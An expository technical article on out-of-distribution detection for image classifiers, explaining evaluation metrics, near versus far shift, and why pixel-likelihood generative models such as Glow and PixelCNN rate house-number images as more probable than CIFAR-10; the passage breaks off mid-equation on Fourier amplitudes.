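# Near-out-of-distribution detection: why pixel-level generative models miss it and what semantic representations change

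## Out-of-distribution detection and what makes a case near

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of telling whether an input to a machine-learning system comes from the same source as the data the system learned from. Inputs from that source are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. The task exists because an ordinary image classifier has to return one of its labels for every input. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model for certain skin lesions that, in a clinic, receives a photograph of some other skin condition or of skin with no lesion. The model will still label the photograph as one of the lesions it was trained on, perhaps with high confidence. An OOD detector should flag the photograph before the model labels it.

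Nearly all detectors compute a score $S(x)$ for the input $x$ and flag the input as OOD if $S(x) \ge \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold. Methods differ mostly in their choice of $S$. It can be a classifier's lack of confidence, the input's distance from the training data, or the improbability of the image under a generative model, $-\log p(x)$.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image detectors, that even the field's founding papers never made the phrase "a different source" precise. Their definition is roughly that a distribution is OOD relative to a reference when almost all of its probability mass lies where the reference has almost none. This is stricter than "a different source", since two sources can overlap considerably. The definition applies to pairs of image and label, so a photograph of a car is OOD for a dataset of animals no matter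 how closely its colours and background resemble theirs. It therefore depends on the label, which a detector never receives.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector scores 20 ID images and 20 OOD images, and a higher score means an image is more likely to be OOD. Ten ID images score 1, nine score 3 and one scores 5. One OOD image scores 0, four score 2 and fifteen score 4.

Detector performance is usually summarized by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Here there are 20 × 20 = 400 pairs. The OOD image at 0 ranks above no ID images. Each of the four at 2 ranks above ten ID images, which makes 40 pairs, and each of the fifteen at 4 ranks above nineteen, which makes 285. The detector ranks 325 of the 400 pairs correctly,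 for an AUROC of 0.81.

AUROC needs no threshold, but a deployed detector does. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the error rate on one class when the threshold gets 95% of the other class right. Its value can therefore depend on which class is called positive. If OOD is the positive class, the detector must flag 19 of the 20 OOD images. To do so, it flags every image that scores 2 or higher, including ten ID images, so FPR95 is 50%. If ID is the positive class, the detector must accept 19 of the 20 ID images. To do so, it accepts every image that scores 3 or lower, including five OOD images, so the same scores give an FPR95 of 25%.

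Papers differ on whether ID or OOD images count as positive, sometimes within a single project. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) counted ID images as positive in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues counted OOD images as positive the following year. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) uses the name FNR95 for what other papers call FPR95. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists papers that cite one another but switch between the two conventions without saying so. The inconsistency persists, with *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) again counting ID images as positive. AUROC is the same under either convention, which is a good reason to prefer it when comparing numbers across papers.

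### Semantic and covariate shift

New data can differ from the training data through semantic shift or covariate shift. In semantic shift, the new data include classes that were absent from training, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives an image of an aeroplane. Covariate shift keeps the same classes but changes their appearance, through lighting, style or image quality, so the classifier might receive a cartoon of a cat. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, describes semantic shift as a change in $P(Y)$ that introduces new classes and covariate shift as a change in $P(X)$, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the label.

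Zhang and colleagues think a detector should not flag the cartoon. For them, a blurry dog is still a dog, so the classifier should recognise it and a detector that rejects it has made a mistake. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) count both kinds of shift as OOD in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The cartoon is also OOD if the definition depends only on an image's source. The disagreement matters when the detector is a model of pixels, because blur or a change of style can alter every pixel in an image without changing its semantic content, which is what the image shows.

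### The test sets

Much of the work on pixel models uses very small images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has a hundred classes. Both come from a larger collection, Tiny Images, so there is hardly any covariate shift between them, as Zhang and colleagues point out. SVHN consists of digits cropped from street-view photographs of house numbers. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces.

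ImageNet-1K is the large-scale counterpart, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. It is usually paired with two sets of OOD images. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, built SSB-Hard from categories of the larger ImageNet-21K that are close in meaning to the ImageNet-1K classes but not among them. The benchmark's version has 49,000 images in 980 categories. NINCO, which Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) built in *In or Out?*, is smaller, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. It is also cleaner, because they checked every image to make sure no ImageNet-1K object was visible, even in the background.

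Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets and found an ImageNet-1K object in 41.6% of the clear cases from SSB-Hard. Some of these objects just happen to be in the background. Others are there because the categories overlap. For example, "rainbow lorikeet" counts as OOD although "lorikeet" is an ImageNet-1K class. Suppose a detector separates every truly OOD image perfectly and treats the contaminated ones as the ordinary ID images they are. It would rank OOD above ID in every comparison for 58.4% of the set and in half the comparisons for the rest, giving an AUROC of about 0.79. A much higher score on SSB-Hard would therefore need explaining. The detector may be responding to an unfamiliar object that appears alongside a familiar one, or to some trace of where the image came from.

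### Near in looks, near in meaning

Near-OOD inputs resemble the ID data, while far-OOD inputs clearly differ from them. For a detector fitted on CIFAR-10, the standard near set is CIFAR-100 and the standard far set is SVHN. This definition doesn't specify what kind of resemblance counts. Yang and colleagues based the distinction on appearance, so their near sets have only semantic shift, while their far sets also have obvious covariate shift.

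*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2023) argues that "near" and "far" were not well defined because no model-independent measure supported them. It proposes classifying a set of images by whether they resemble the training data in appearance and in meaning. ID images match the training data in both, while "shifted" images look different but keep the same meaning. Near-OOD images look similar but have a different meaning, and far-OOD images differ in both appearance and meaning.

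To test detectors on near cases in this sense, Mukhoti and colleagues generated images with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They added two terms to its objective. One rewarded images with a small perceptual distance from the training images. The other rewarded images on which an ensemble of classifiers disagreed, as a stand-in for unfamiliar meaning. The generated images were hard for existing detectors. On ImageNet, a vision transformer that used its own softmax confidence as the score had an AUROC of 0.91 on OpenImage-O, a set of real photographs, but only 0.76 on the generated images. However, the generated images consist of patches of the original class in the wrong order, which no one could recognise as an object. They differ in meaning from the training data only in that they have no clear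 meaning. CIFAR-100 is a more natural example of near data because it contains real objects from new classes.

SSB-Hard is near in the other sense, because its makers chose categories that are close in meaning. Any similarity in appearance is a by-product. For a dataset of cat photographs, a photograph of a teapot on the same sofa is near in appearance but far in meaning, while an ink drawing of a lynx is near in meaning but far in appearance. A detector could be good at detecting one kind of near case and very poor at detecting the other.

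A third usage defines a test set as near if existing detectors do badly on it. Zhang and colleagues sorted the CIFAR test sets by content, but used this definition for ImageNet because they found its thousand classes too diverse to do the same. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still follows this practice, which makes near-OOD harder than far-OOD on ImageNet by construction.

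Some researchers have tried to replace the labels with measurements. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that being OOD is a matter of degree, and question how far an "African bush elephant" can be from an "African elephant". They split the features of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, into a semantic half and a covariate half, then used these to sort ImageNet-21K images into eight levels of each kind of shift from ImageNet-1K. All the detectors they tested were built on an ImageNet classifier, and most gained nearly 40% in AUROC between the smallest semantic shift and the largest. A detector based on nearest neighbours among the features gained 6.6 points per semantic level and lost only 2.2 per covariate level. This is decent evidence that closeness in meaning is what makes a case hard for classifier-based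 detectors. However, CLIP, which was used to measure the shifts, is itself a semantic encoder, and none of the detectors modelled pixels.

Measured this way, some common far-OOD labels look doubtful. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, grouped datasets by their distance in CLIP's features, and SVHN, the standard far case for CIFAR, fell in the middle group. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) examined four sets that had long served as far-OOD for ImageNet. At a similarity threshold that 95% of held-out ImageNet images passed, between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images in these sets also passed. This shows that the sets were not labelled "far" because of their visual distance from ImageNet, but it does not show that they are inseparable from it, since the test compares each image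 only with its nearest neighbour.

A far set can also be hard to detect. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took ODIN, a detector that scores images by an adjusted softmax confidence, and set its threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. It missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, which the benchmarks class as near, and 50.9% of the house numbers, which they class as far.

### Four ways to a pixel likelihood

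A CIFAR image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A pixel likelihood is the probability density that a generative model assigns to such a list. Four families of generative model provide this density or a bound on it.

Autoregressive models take the numbers in a fixed order and predict each from those before it. The chain rule of probability then gives the likelihood of the whole image exactly:

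$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{3072} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

A network outputs a distribution over the possible values of $x_i$, and the model looks up the probability of the observed value. This probability is high for a pixel in the middle of a clear sky, which is easy to predict from its neighbours, and lower for a pixel in gravel.

A normalizing flow, such as RealNVP or Glow, is an invertible function $f$ that turns an image into a list $z = f(x)$ of the same length, with a simple distribution $p_Z$, typically a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula carries the density back to the image:

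$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|.$$

The first term is high when $z$ lies near the centre of the Gaussian. The second corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. Designers choose the layers of $f$ so that this determinant is quick to compute, and the likelihood is again exact.

Variational autoencoders assume that a short hidden code $z$ lies behind each image. One network, the decoder, gives a distribution $p(x \mid z)$ over images for each code; another gives a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over plausible codes for each image. The exact likelihood would require an integral over all possible codes, which nobody can compute, so the model settles for a lower bound:

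$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image from its code. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes codes that deviate from the prior distribution $p(z)$.

Diffusion models add Gaussian noise to an image step by step until nothing else is left, and train a network to undo the steps. One can read such a model as a variational autoencoder with a long chain of hidden codes, the noisy images $x_t$, and it yields the same kind of bound:

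$$-\log p(x) \le C + \sum_t w_t \, \mathbb{E}\, \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of it, $w_t$ is a weight for each noise level, and $C$ collects the terms for the two ends of the chain. By this measure, an image is probable if the network can remove the noise well at every noise level. A deterministic version of the process works like a continuous normalizing flow and gives the likelihood itself, up to numerical error.

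The mathematics differs, but the training goal is much the same. Each model is trained to make the training images probable, and all 3,072 numbers in an image count towards that probability. The goal gives no extra weight to the few numbers that determine whether the picture shows a cat or a dog.

### What an encoder keeps

An encoder is a network $h$ that turns an image into another list of numbers, called its features or representation, which may leave out most of the information in the pixels. In the notation of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, a classifier consists of an encoder, which produces the features, and a final linear layer, which turns them into class scores. Self-supervised learning trains an encoder without human labels, using tasks made from the images themselves, such as filling in a hidden patch or recognising that two crops come from the same photograph.

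A detector can then work on the features and ignore the pixels. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$\sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the training features and $\Sigma$ their covariance, so that a departure counts for more in directions in which the training features hardly vary. Fitting a density model to the features is just as possible. The choice between pixels and features is therefore separate from the choice between a density and a distance, a point that comparisons of finished systems tend to blur.

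A classifier's features capture only the distinctions its training led it to learn. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then used the Mahalanobis distance on its features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the classifier could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs.

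### The hypothesis

The case for detecting out-of-distribution inputs by pixel likelihood goes back at least to 1994, when Christopher Bishop assumed that a density model would give novel inputs low likelihood. By 2023, Zhang and colleagues had excluded generative detectors from their benchmark, reasoning that they were generally less competitive and had not yet been shown to scale to ImageNet.

In *FORTE*, Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024) "speculate" that generative detectors fail on near-OOD inputs partly because the underlying models "focused on the pixels rather than the semantic content of the data". These inputs are "near" in Mukhoti's sense: their pixels may be similar to those of in-distribution images while their content is quite different. Ganguly and colleagues propose this as one cause among several, alongside errors in the estimated likelihoods and the difference between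 a probable image and a typical one. They also hypothesize that better detectors will come from using self-supervised encoders to estimate the typical set, the region where nearly all samples of a distribution fall. Their own detector, Forte, does this.

Semantic representations could improve near-out-of-distribution detection even if similar pixels are not the reason pixel-level models fail. A detector built on a large pretrained encoder differs from a pixel model in its score and amount of training data as well as its representation, and any of these might explain a better result. A fairer test of the similar-pixels explanation would keep the density model fixed and replace the pixels with features. That explanation also cannot account for a pixel model's failure on SVHN, if it does fail there, because house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in both pixels and content.

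## A model trained on CIFAR-10 scores house numbers and CIFAR-100

In his 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop argued for flagging improbable inputs. Industry was slow to adopt neural networks, partly because it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop saw novel inputs as an important source of error, so he devised a numerical measure of novelty and tried it on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. In its simplest form, his rule flags an input $x$ if its log-likelihood $\log p(x)$ falls below a threshold.

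Bishop's rule is well justified if novel inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere in the space of possible images. The best possible test of whether $x$ came from $p$ or from another known distribution $q$ compares the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ with a threshold. Nobody knows $q$ in advance, but under this assumption it is constant, so only $p(x)$ matters. House numbers, however, occupy a tiny part of that space, and if $p(x)$ is high there, the rule accepts all of them.

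### House numbers come out as more probable

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested Bishop's idea, which they say a workshop panel was still proposing in 2017. They trained two flows (Glow and RealNVP), an autoregressive model (PixelCNN) and a variational autoencoder. They trained each model on one dataset, then used it to score test images from that dataset and from another. The main pairs were CIFAR-10 with SVHN, and FashionMNIST with MNIST, which contain small greyscale pictures of clothes and handwritten digits respectively. They also trained Glow on CelebA and on ImageNet.

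The results are in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/d$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 on SVHN. Over 3,072 values, that gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the density at a typical SVHN image is roughly $2^{3300}$ times that at a typical CIFAR-10 image. Glow trained on FashionMNIST averaged 2.96 on clothes and 1.83 on digits. In both cases, Bishop's rule would reject most of the familiar images before many of the unfamiliar ones.

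Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The whole SVHN histogram sat at higher likelihoods, so a few odd images had not distorted the averages. SVHN also had higher likelihoods throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder showed the same reversal on both main pairs. Of the inputs they tried, the CIFAR-10 Glow assigned the highest likelihood to a uniform mid-grey square, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

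Later models behave the same way. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, trained another PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 and measured 3.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 2.13 on SVHN. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, used a continuous flow with a modern architecture and training method. Detecting SVHN images by its likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.105, far worse than guessing.

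The reversal happens in only one direction. A Glow model trained on SVHN assigns a lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers, as Bishop would have expected.

### A reversed score and an overlapping score

The 2018 experiments tested CIFAR-100 only on a model trained on ImageNet, so they didn't show how a model trained on CIFAR-10 scores it. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested CIFAR-10 models on both house numbers and CIFAR-100, using Glow and a later version of PixelCNN. The AUROCs below are for the raw likelihood. LSUN is a collection of photographs, largely of rooms and outdoor scenes.

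| Trained on | OOD images | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.126 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.748 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.491 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.979 |

The first two rows show different kinds of failure. Glow orders SVHN and CIFAR-10 images backwards, giving the house number the higher likelihood in 91 of every 100 pairs. Its ordering of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images is close to random.

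A backwards ordering is still informative, since flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones turns an AUROC of 0.088 into 0.912. But a detector's designer has to choose the direction before seeing any OOD data, and the flipped rule would score only 0.307 on LSUN. Flagging both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods avoids this choice. When Bomatter and colleagues did this with their own model, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.105 to 0.790.

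None of this helps when the scores overlap. Suppose the ID and OOD scores have exactly the same distribution, and let $A$ be whatever set of scores the detector flags. Then

$$P_{\text{OOD}}\big(\log p(x) \in A\big) = P_{\text{ID}}\big(\log p(x) \in A\big).$$

To catch 30% of the OOD images, the detector must also reject 30% of the ID images. This holds for any choice of $A$, so flipping the sign or adding a second threshold doesn't help. The detector needs some other measurement of the image.

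Glow's likelihoods for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 coincide when plotted in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020). An AUROC near 0.5 does not prove such an overlap by itself, because the OOD scores might split evenly between very high and very low values, which a two-sided rule would catch. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) applies a two-sided test to whole batches. The test flagged every batch of ten SVHN images but only about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 images.

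In the table, the choice of CIFAR training set also seems to make little difference. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns the CIFAR-100 image the lower likelihood in 51.7% of pairs. Glow trained on CIFAR-100 assigns the CIFAR-10 image the lower likelihood in 49.2% of pairs, and therefore the CIFAR-100 image the lower likelihood in the other 50.8%. Swapping the training set changes the CIFAR-100 share by less than one percentage point. Some of this agreement may arise because Schirrmeister and colleagues started all these models from ones already trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR datasets.

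The overlap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 scores is the more serious failure for near-OOD detection, but most discussion is about the reversal. The reversal is more startling, since nobody would confuse a frog with a house number, whereas many CIFAR-100 photographs could pass for CIFAR-10 photographs. Repairs also look good on it, because merely restoring the right order can take the AUROC from 0.09 to above 0.9. Schirrmeister and colleagues note that one earlier repair, a likelihood ratio, had only one test on colour images, with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Papers still introduce the subject through the reversal. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026), for example, describes the trouble with likelihood as OOD inputs scoring higher than ID data. Specialists noticed the overlap early on, and *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) lists CIFAR-10 against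 CIFAR-100 among the particularly difficult pairs.

### Why smaller variance means higher likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues examined separately the two terms of the log-likelihood in a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the latent density $\log p_Z(f(x))$ and the log-determinant. SVHN scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 on the latent density and much higher on the log-determinant, which suggested that the determinant caused SVHN's higher likelihood. To test this, they built a constant-volume Glow, whose coupling layers can shift values but not scale them, so that the determinant is the same for every image, and found that SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

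The constant-volume model is simple enough to analyse. Let $p^*$ be the distribution of the training data, $q$ the distribution of some other dataset, and $x_0$ a fixed reference image. A second-order Taylor expansion of the model's log-likelihood around $x_0$ gives

$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^\top (x-x_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_0)^\top H (x-x_0),$$

where $g$ is the gradient at $x_0$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Now average this over $q$, average it over $p^*$, and subtract. The constant cancels. If both datasets have the same mean and $x_0$ is that mean, the gradient term vanishes too, leaving

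$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[H(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big],$$

where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariances of the two datasets.

With a Gaussian latent density of variance $\sigma^2$ and a constant determinant, $\log p(x)$ is $-\lVert f(x)\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Differentiating twice gives

$$H = -\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big[J^\top J + \sum_i f_i(x_0)\,\nabla^2 f_i(x_0)\Big],$$

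where $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives of $f$ at $x_0$. Nalisnick and colleagues set the sum over $i$ to zero and treated different pixel values as uncorrelated, so that only the variances remain. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3} \alpha_c^2\,\big(V_c^{p^*} - V_c^{q}\big).$$

Here $V_c$ is the variance in colour channel $c$, summed over all pixel positions, and $\alpha_c$ depends on the model's weights. Since $\alpha_c^2$ cannot be negative, a dataset with less variance in every channel gets the higher expected likelihood, whatever the weights. SVHN, which in the paper's phrase "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, has less variance in all three channels (49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10), so the formula predicts the reversal.

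The derivation takes several liberties:

- **The expansion** is accurate only near the mean image, and real photographs are a long way from it. Nalisnick and colleagues themselves call the approximation crude.
- **Equal means** hold only roughly. The average SVHN image differs from the average CIFAR-10 image by up to 38 steps, on a scale of 256, at some positions.
- **Uncorrelated pixels** are the least realistic assumption, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually almost the same. Variance cannot be the whole story, and the smoothness of an image turns out to matter as well.
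- **The dropped sum** could have either sign. It does vanish if the flow sends the mean image to the centre of the Gaussian, but nothing in the training guarantees that. The $J^\top J$ term, by contrast, favours the dataset with less variance for any $J$, provided the pixels are uncorrelated.

The formula also doesn't cover the ordinary Glow, in which the determinant varies from image to image.

Its predictions still match the results well. Swapping the two datasets reverses the sign, which fits the AUROC of 0.983 for the model trained on SVHN. ImageNet has more variance than either CIFAR dataset or SVHN, and the model trained on ImageNet gave all three a higher likelihood than ImageNet itself. The margin was modest for the CIFAR datasets and large for SVHN.

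Changing an image's contrast is a more direct test, because it changes the variance without changing what the image shows. When Nalisnick and colleagues reduced contrast by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihood rose for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. Bomatter and colleagues treated CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast as OOD, and their flow's likelihood detected them with an AUROC of only 0.19.

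### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

A toy model shows both failures without any neural network. Let the model be a standard Gaussian in $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions, one for each value in a CIFAR image, and let the training data come from exactly that distribution. The model is then perfect, and its score is

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2,$$

which depends only on the distance of $x$ from the origin.

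If a dataset has mean zero and variance $v$ in every dimension, the average of $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is $dv$, so its average score is $-\tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{dv}{2}$. The last term is $-1{,}536$ for the training data, where $v = 1$, and $-768$ for a dataset with $v = 0.5$. The second dataset scores 768 nats (units of log-likelihood with natural logarithms) higher on average. The training scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}$, or about 39 nats, so the gap is nearly 20 standard deviations. If the second dataset is also Gaussian, its AUROC is practically zero. A dataset with $v = 2$ would score 1,536 nats lower than the training data, and Bishop's rule would easily detect it.

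A perfect model can give its highest scores to data it would practically never produce, because the probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume. The log-density is highest at the origin, 1,536 nats above the average training score, but in 3,072 dimensions there is next to no volume near the origin. Almost every training point lies in a thin shell about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ from the origin, called the typical set of the Gaussian. The points with $v = 0.5$ lie about 39 away, where the model practically never samples. The mid-grey square that Glow scored so highly seems to be the counterpart of the origin, though researchers disagree about how far this explains the failure of real models.

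A rule that accepts only scores close to the training average would catch the dataset with $v = 0.5$. Suppose a third dataset has mean zero and variance 1 in every dimension, but its values follow some pattern. Its average $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is again $d$, so its average score equals that of the training data whatever the pattern depicts. If its distances from the origin also have the same spread, the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and no rule based on them can tell the datasets apart. Shuffling all 3,072 values of a training point, or reversing all their signs, would not change its score.

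Real models capture more than this. Glow assigns lower likelihoods to images with shuffled pixels because it has learned that neighbouring pixels tend to match. But CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 in that respect, as well as in its means and variances, so the likelihoods of the two datasets coincide.

A pixel model can give two datasets similar likelihoods even when their images do not look alike. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues doubled the contrast of SVHN, its likelihoods under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, previously too high, fell to match those of CIFAR-10. Bomatter and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.496 when they tested their CIFAR-10 model on CelebA. A two-sided rule lowered it to 0.421 because the faces' scores cluster more tightly than those of CIFAR-10 images. Neither high-contrast house numbers nor celebrities' faces are near-OOD for CIFAR-10 in the usual sense, so a pixel model's failure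 on CIFAR-100 is weak evidence that visual resemblance causes the failure.

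## What the likelihood of Glow and RealNVP responds to

The variance formula ignores the relationships between neighbouring pixels, so it fails to predict how strongly a little noise can lower the likelihood. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) added Gaussian noise to the SVHN test images and scored them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.0064 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels, so it is practically invisible. The likelihoods of the SVHN images dropped below those of the CIFAR-10 images. The formula predicts that SVHN would keep nearly all of its advantage, because the noise raised its pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still far below CIFAR-10's 0.06262.

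Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, saw the same effect as they gradually increased the noise. Once its standard deviation passed about 0.01, Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA separated the noisy house numbers from their own test images almost perfectly. *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2022) reports that small changes also affect the likelihood of familiar images. Moving each pixel value by at most one brightness level, which people can hardly see, lowers the likelihood enough to cancel out recent advances in density modelling.

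Such noise adds almost no variance, but no model can predict it from the surrounding pixels. Two papers from 2020 had already attributed the behaviour of flows to this sort of local prediction. Schirrmeister and colleagues compared Glow's likelihoods with much cruder measurements of the same images. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, examined what individual layers of RealNVP and Glow compute.

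### Differences between neighbouring pixels

Schirrmeister and colleagues built a crude likelihood using only the differences between neighbouring pixels, so an image scores well if its differences are common ones. The Spearman correlation between this likelihood and Glow's was above 0.83, where 1 means that two scores rank the images in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. A score that uses no information about shapes or objects therefore ranks images in much the same order as Glow does.

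Glow models trained on different datasets also assigned likelihoods that correlated above 0.96, so the choice of training data has little effect on which images the model rates as probable. Glow trained on SVHN detects CIFAR-10 images very well, but little of this success comes from its training data. Kirichenko and colleagues found that SVHN gets the highest likelihood whichever dataset the flow was trained on. In their tests, a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave the SVHN image the higher likelihood in 94.5% of pairs, and training on SVHN instead raised this only to 99.1%.

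In 2026, Lu and colleagues used a trained Glow to find the least likely 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, which are busy and heavily textured, and trained a new Glow on those alone. The new model ranked the CIFAR-10 test images in the same order as the original, with a Spearman correlation of 1.00. When they trained on only the single least likely image, the correlations with the original ranking were still 0.89 and 0.84 at two points in training, so the model assigned higher likelihood to smooth images without having been trained on any. Even a Glow with random, untrained weights had a correlation of 0.48, which suggests that this tendency is partly due to the architecture.

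Other kinds of model rank images similarly, though not all for the same reason. PixelCNN++'s ranking correlated with a diffusion model's (0.89) and with JPEG file size (0.90), with smaller files ranked as more probable. An untrained PixelCNN++ showed no such preference for smaller files (0.02), and one trained on a single image showed hardly any (0.13). Lu and colleagues also derived densities from self-supervised encoders by measuring how much each encoder stretches the space around an image. On enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the ranking from one encoder, DINOv2, was unrelated to those from PixelCNN++ and the diffusion model, but correlated moderately (0.42) with the ranking from another encoder, I-JEPA. On ImageNet, DINOv2 also assigned higher density to simpler images.

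A reviewer of Schirrmeister and colleagues' paper objected to the claim that low-level features "dominate" the likelihood. The reviewer pointed out that a Spearman correlation shows only that two quantities rise and fall together, and that the paper had tested just one low-level feature. The objection is partly right. Suppose smoothness makes likelihoods vary from image to image with a standard deviation of 1,000 bits, and two models each add an unrelated term for semantic content with a standard deviation of 20 bits. Their likelihoods would still have a Pearson correlation of $1000^2/(1000^2+20^2)$, or 0.9996. A correlation of 0.96 therefore shows that anything a flow has learned about content makes little difference to the ranking, but not that the flow has learned nothing about content.

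### Amplitude and phase

A second experiment by Schirrmeister and colleagues separates an image's texture from its recognisable content. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves of light and dark, each with its own spacing and direction. The amplitude of a wave is its strength, and its phase is the position of its crests. Edges appear where the crests of many waves line up, so an image rebuilt with the amplitudes of a frog and the phases of a lorry looks like a strangely textured lorry. In symbols, the mixed image is

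$$x_{\text{mix}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(A_{\text{frog}}\; e^{i\phi_{\text{lorry}}}\big),$$

where $A$ and $\phi$ are the amplitudes and phases and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse transform.

Across many such mixtures, the likelihood of the mixed image correlated above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases. Glow's ranking therefore tracks the amplitudes, which carry little of the recognisable content.

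This result is closely related to the one about neighbouring pixels. If the image wraps round at its edges, the squared differences between horizontal neighbours add up to

$$\sum_u (x_u - x_{u+1})^2 \;\propto\; \sum_k A_k^2\,\big\lvert 1 - e^{2\pi i k_1/32}\big\rvert^2,$$

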